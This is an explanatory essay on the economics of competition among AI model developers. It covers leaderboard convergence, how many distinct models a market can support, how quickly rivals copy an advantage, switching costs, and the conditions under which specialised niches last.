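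Competition may also fail to reach a stable outcome. If a slightly better model wins nearly every comparison, a developer that is behind gains more by overtaking the leader than by improving a little, and the former leader then has the same reason to respond. *Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) describes similar behaviour in August 2024, when Google DeepMind took first place on a leading public leaderboard and OpenAI regained it with an update released within a week.

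### Evidence from a public leaderboard

*Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* also examines data from LM Arena, a site where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The data cover 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. The site turns votes into ratings, and a model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of comparisons between them. The researchers used eight categories that had ratings throughout the period, including coding, mathematics, creative writing and instruction following.

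To get a profile of where each developer was unusually strong or weak, the researchers took the scores of its highest-rated model and subtracted the model's overall strength and the average for each category. The average similarity between developers' profiles was −0.048, almost the same as the −0.051 they got by shuffling the scores among developers.

The researchers conclude from this that there is little evidence of a common profile, but their method could hardly have found one shared by all developers. They had to subtract the category averages because ratings in different categories have no common zero point. If every developer were much better at coding than at writing, this subtraction would remove the pattern. The test can still reveal groups of similar developers.

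It did find some groups. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic were relatively strong at following instructions and handling long requests. Models from Google and Meta were relatively strong at creative writing and long conversations, and weaker at coding and mathematics. These strengths and weaknesses are relative, so a Google model could still beat most others at coding.

Some developers also kept the same strengths and weaknesses through more than two years of rapid change. Of 104 combinations of a developer and a category, 29 were either always above or always below what the developer's overall rating predicted. If the signs had been random each quarter, fewer than one would be expected by chance. This comparison overstates the evidence because the quarters are not independent: successive models from one developer have much in common, and one model can stay on top for several quarters. Cohere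 was consistently better at creative writing than its overall rating predicted, and Anthropic was consistently worse in the English category. Differences from the predicted ratings grew at first and then shrank, so developers have recently become less specialised.

### Catching up

The researchers also tested whether developers improve more in categories where they are further behind. They compared successive top models from 12 developers, covering 106 releases. When a developer was 10 points further behind the best rival in a category, its next model improved by 4.8 points more there. The link was positive for 10 of the 12 developers.

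Faster improvement in weak categories is compatible with lasting strengths, because the regression gives each developer its own usual rate of improvement in each category. Suppose a developer is normally 30 points behind in creative writing. If it falls 40 points behind, 10 more than usual, the estimate implies that its next model will make up 4.8 points more than it otherwise would. The estimate doesn't imply that the developer will ever close its usual 30-point gap.

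Some of this would happen without competition. If one release is unusually weak at mathematics for its developer, the next will probably be more typical. To check for errors in the ratings, the researchers estimated each rating twice, using separate halves of a sample of votes. Chance alone produced an effect of about 1 point for a 10-point gap, so it can't explain the 4.8. But real changes in quality between releases would also produce an effect. The researchers also found no sign that a stronger rival led to a better next model once they accounted for the developer's previous model. That suggests developers were fixing their own weaknesses, whether or not a rival was stronger in those areas.

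In the paper's theory, if developers caught up completely, their models would have the same profile as well as the same level. Suppose each developer closes at least a fixed share of its gap in every capability each period, and returns on investment eventually shrink towards zero. Improvements then shrink towards zero, and so do the gaps. Because this happens in every capability, all the models approach the same profile. Strengths therefore last only if some developers cannot catch up completely or have no reason to.

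The leading models have become closer in quality. Between July 2024 and September 2026, the leader's margin fell by 53% over the 10th-ranked model and by 66% over the 50th. The number of developers within 100 points of the leader rose 2.4-fold. Part of this may reflect a longer list of models, because if developers release more models across the same range of quality, the 10th best will be closer to the best.

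The researchers caution that none of these results shows that leaderboards or competition caused the changes. Developers' methods improved over the same period, and the data include no comparable market without leaderboards. Differences in ratings by category may also matter little to users. The ratings don't show which requests each model fails on, so a buyer can't use them to work out which models would provide a good second opinion.

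### How many distinct models a market can support

Variety is expensive when each new product has a large fixed cost. In *Monopolistic Competition and Optimum Product Diversity* (1977), Dixit and Stiglitz analysed this problem as a choice between quantity and diversity. With fewer products, society pays fewer fixed costs and can make more of each product, but customers have less choice.

Their central case gives a simple formula for the number of products. Suppose a developer loses e% of its sales when it raises its price by 1%. Its most profitable price leaves a share 1/e of its revenue after running costs. To pay a fixed cost F, it therefore needs revenue of eF. If customers spend S in total and developers enter until another would make a loss, the number of developers is

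n = S / (eF)

Suppose customers spend $100 billion a year and it costs $5 billion a year to keep a leading model up to date. If e is 4, each developer needs $20 billion in revenue, and the market can support five. If the models are closer substitutes and e is 10, each needs $50 billion, and the market can support only two. The market therefore has trouble supporting many near-equivalent models, because customers who see little difference between them won't pay much above running costs.

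In the formula, doubling both F and S leaves n unchanged, so rising training costs need not reduce the number of developers. In 2024, Korinek and Vipra cited an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models had roughly tripled each year. They thought it was unclear whether these costs or expected revenue would grow faster.

Adapting a model costs far less than training a base model, so variety can be cheap at that stage. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025; version dated November 2026) cites a count of more than 150,000 published models derived from Alibaba's Qwen models alone. A market can therefore have thousands of specialised products that share the mistakes of a few base models.

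A market won't necessarily produce the most valuable models. Dixit and Stiglitz found that when e is constant, as in the formula, the market does as well as it can without subsidies. But when products differ in demand, the market tends to neglect those that a few people want very much. Their example is opera, compared with football. Spence had reached similar results in 1976.

Suppose two specialised models would each cost $7 million to build and nothing to run, and each has four possible customers. The table shows the most each customer would pay.

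| Model | Four customers' values ($ million) | Total value | Highest revenue at a single price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare-disease model | 6, 3, 2, 1 | 12 | 6 |
| Invoice model | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 8 | 8 |

The developer would build the invoice model instead of the rare-disease model, even though the rare-disease model is worth more to its customers. It could make both models profitable by charging each customer a different price. Private contracts make this easier than public price lists do, but the developer would need to know how much each customer values the model.

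Mankiw and Whinston's *Free entry and social inefficiency* describes the opposite problem, in which too many firms enter a market where products are alike. A new firm counts all its sales as a gain, even those it takes from rivals. If another near-equivalent model costs $5 billion and earns $6 billion, mostly by taking customers from existing models, its developer profits. But if the new model benefits customers by only $1 billion in total, society has spent $5 billion to gain $1 billion. A market can therefore have too many near-equivalent general models and too few specialised ones.

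### How quickly rivals copy an advantage

A specialised capability has to pay for itself before rivals match it. Suppose a developer spends $60 million making its model unusually good at tax law, which earns it an extra $10 million a month until another model is as good. The developer needs a lead of more than six months to make a profit. If rivals catch up in four, it loses $20 million. Rivals can shorten the lead by distilling the model.

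General capabilities have spread quickly. Korinek and Vipra write that GPT-4 had a clear technical lead in September 2023. A year later, 14 companies had models that rated higher than the original GPT-4. Elon Musk's xAI reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. Meanwhile, OpenAI cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 18 months, and many observers thought that leading developers' prices barely covered their running costs.

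This is close to what economists call Bertrand competition, in which sellers of identical goods undercut each other until prices equal running costs, leaving nothing to pay for training. Developers must then find other income, merge, leave the market or offer something different. Korinek and Vipra suggest that rising costs contributed to several 2024 deals in which smaller developers lost staff. Microsoft, for example, hired most of Inflection AI's staff and paid $650 million to license its technology.

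Developers can differ in ways other than capability. Some make small models that run on laptops or phones. Meta released the weights of its Llama models, partly because the first one was too weak to compete with the leading paid models, but it did not release the weights of its 2026 model, Muse Spark. Google and Microsoft build models into their office software. These differences can reduce price competition without giving users different answers.

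Imitation could also become harder. Korinek and Vipra point out that a developer with better internal models can use them to build the next ones faster. If this advantage grows, the leader might pull away from other developers. That would end the crowding at the top but not necessarily lead to specialisation, because one developer could be ahead at everything.

### Market shares and customers who use several models

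The market for language models started out concentrated. Korinek and Vipra report that at the end of 2023, OpenAI received 39% of spending on generative AI, and Microsoft received another 30% through products that also used OpenAI's models. Google received 7%. So two sellers could have most of the market while supplying essentially the same models.

More recent data from OpenRouter, which gives customers access to many developers' models, show use spreading across developers and models. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* calculates the effective number of developers as 1 divided by the sum of their squared shares of use. For example, three developers with shares of 50%, 30% and 20% count as about 2.6 equally used developers. Between January 2025 and August 2026, the effective number of developers on OpenRouter rose by a factor of 2.7, and the effective number of models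 by a factor of 2.4.

Customers mostly chose strong models. Models within 150 points of the leader on LM Arena accounted for 70% of the text processed on OpenRouter. A model 150 points behind would win about 30% of comparisons with the leader, so it seems that many customers accepted a somewhat weaker model, perhaps because it was cheaper, faster or better at their task.

OpenRouter's customers probably switch models more freely than most, since people use it to reach several models through one service. OpenRouter also chooses the model automatically for some requests. The totals don't show whether each customer uses several models or different customers have each settled on one. Even if each customer uses several, the models may be nearly equivalent, since customers who see no difference between models can spread their use evenly among them.

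### Why customers stay with a model

Customers who build products on a model learn how to get good results from it, and some of that knowledge is useless with another model. Suppose a firm could save $200,000 a year by switching but would have to spend $500,000 rewriting its instructions and repeating its tests. Switching pays only if the firm expects to use the new model for more than two and a half years. If better tools halved the cost of switching, the firm would recover it in 15 months.

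Xu and colleagues analyse how a developer might respond to this kind of learning. In their mathematical model, a developer sets its fee and decides how much technical information and access to give a firm that builds products on its model. More openness makes the model easier to adapt, but it also helps the firm adapt a rival's model later. The developer has three main strategies, depending on how much the firm learns from using its model:

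| How much the firm learns | Fee | Openness | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little | High | Full | The firm later switches to the rival |
| More | High | Restricted | The firm stays |
| Most | Low | Partial, but greater | The firm uses the model heavily, learns more and stays |

The developer has more trouble keeping the firm if the firm can take its experience to another model. Requiring full openness can also backfire in the third case. The developer can no longer keep the firm, so it stops offering a low fee, and the firm adapts the model less in the first period. Xu and colleagues prove these results under stated assumptions but do not test them with market data.

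Switching costs can help near-equivalent models survive together. If each developer's customers find it expensive to leave, each developer can charge more than its running costs without making its model different. Customer loyalty is therefore weak evidence that a model has a distinctive capability. Switching costs also make it harder for a newcomer to win customers, because its model has to be better or cheaper by enough to repay the cost of moving.

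This matters less to customers who add a model and keep their old one. Xu and colleagues mention the coding tool Cursor, which combines models from several developers. Korinek and Vipra note that flat subscription fees discourage people from paying for more than one service, and suggest services that offer several developers' models for a single fee. Such services would make it easier for a specialised model to get the small share of requests it handles best.

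### What makes a niche last

Private data can protect a developer's niche if rivals cannot buy or imitate it. Korinek and Vipra note that Google, Meta and xAI train on material from their own or related platforms, and that many news sites block developers' crawlers. But much of the data best suited to a specialised job belongs to customers. A manufacturer with decades of production records can use them to adapt a general model. The manufacturer then gets most of the benefit from specialising, and the developer can keep selling the same general model to everyone.

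A model's answers can also reveal part of what it learned from private data. If a developer sells the model's medical advice to the public, rivals may be able to learn from the answers, but they have much less to copy if a hospital uses the model only internally.

Lasting differences in cost encourage developers to specialise only if they favour particular capabilities. Google designs its own chips, which may lower the cost of everything it trains but gives it no reason to specialise. A company with a large staff of chemists who can check a model's answers has an advantage specific to chemistry. That advantage may fade if rivals can hire similar experts or use automatic checks instead.

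Varied evaluations can make developers specialise even when their costs are identical. Suppose the two developers in the contest are equally productive at everything, but their customers test the models differently. One developer's customers give the first capability 80% of the weight, and the other's give 80% to the second. Each developer then invests about 1.8 units in the capability its customers favour and nothing in the other. If both groups of customers relied on a leaderboard that weighted the capabilities equally, both developers would invest 1.25 units in each capability and build the same model.

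The last condition is that enough buyers value difference itself, such as hospitals that want a second opinion or the competing users in Raghavan's theory. Suppose customers spend $9 billion a year on general models, split equally among developers of near-equivalent models, and $1 billion on a model that makes different mistakes. If both kinds cost the same to build and earned the same profit per dollar of sales, a new developer would earn more from the different model only if more than nine developers, including itself, would otherwise share the general market.

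Price competition lowers the number of developers at which specialising becomes more profitable. If developers of near-equivalent models keep 20 cents of each dollar as profit and the developer of a different model keeps 60, specialising is more profitable once more than three developers would share the general market. Crowding among the leading models can therefore make a niche more attractive, as long as buyers can recognise what the specialised model offers. A hospital that picks its second model by leaderboard score can't tell whether that model repeats the first one's mistakes, so a developer would earn nothing extra for avoiding them.
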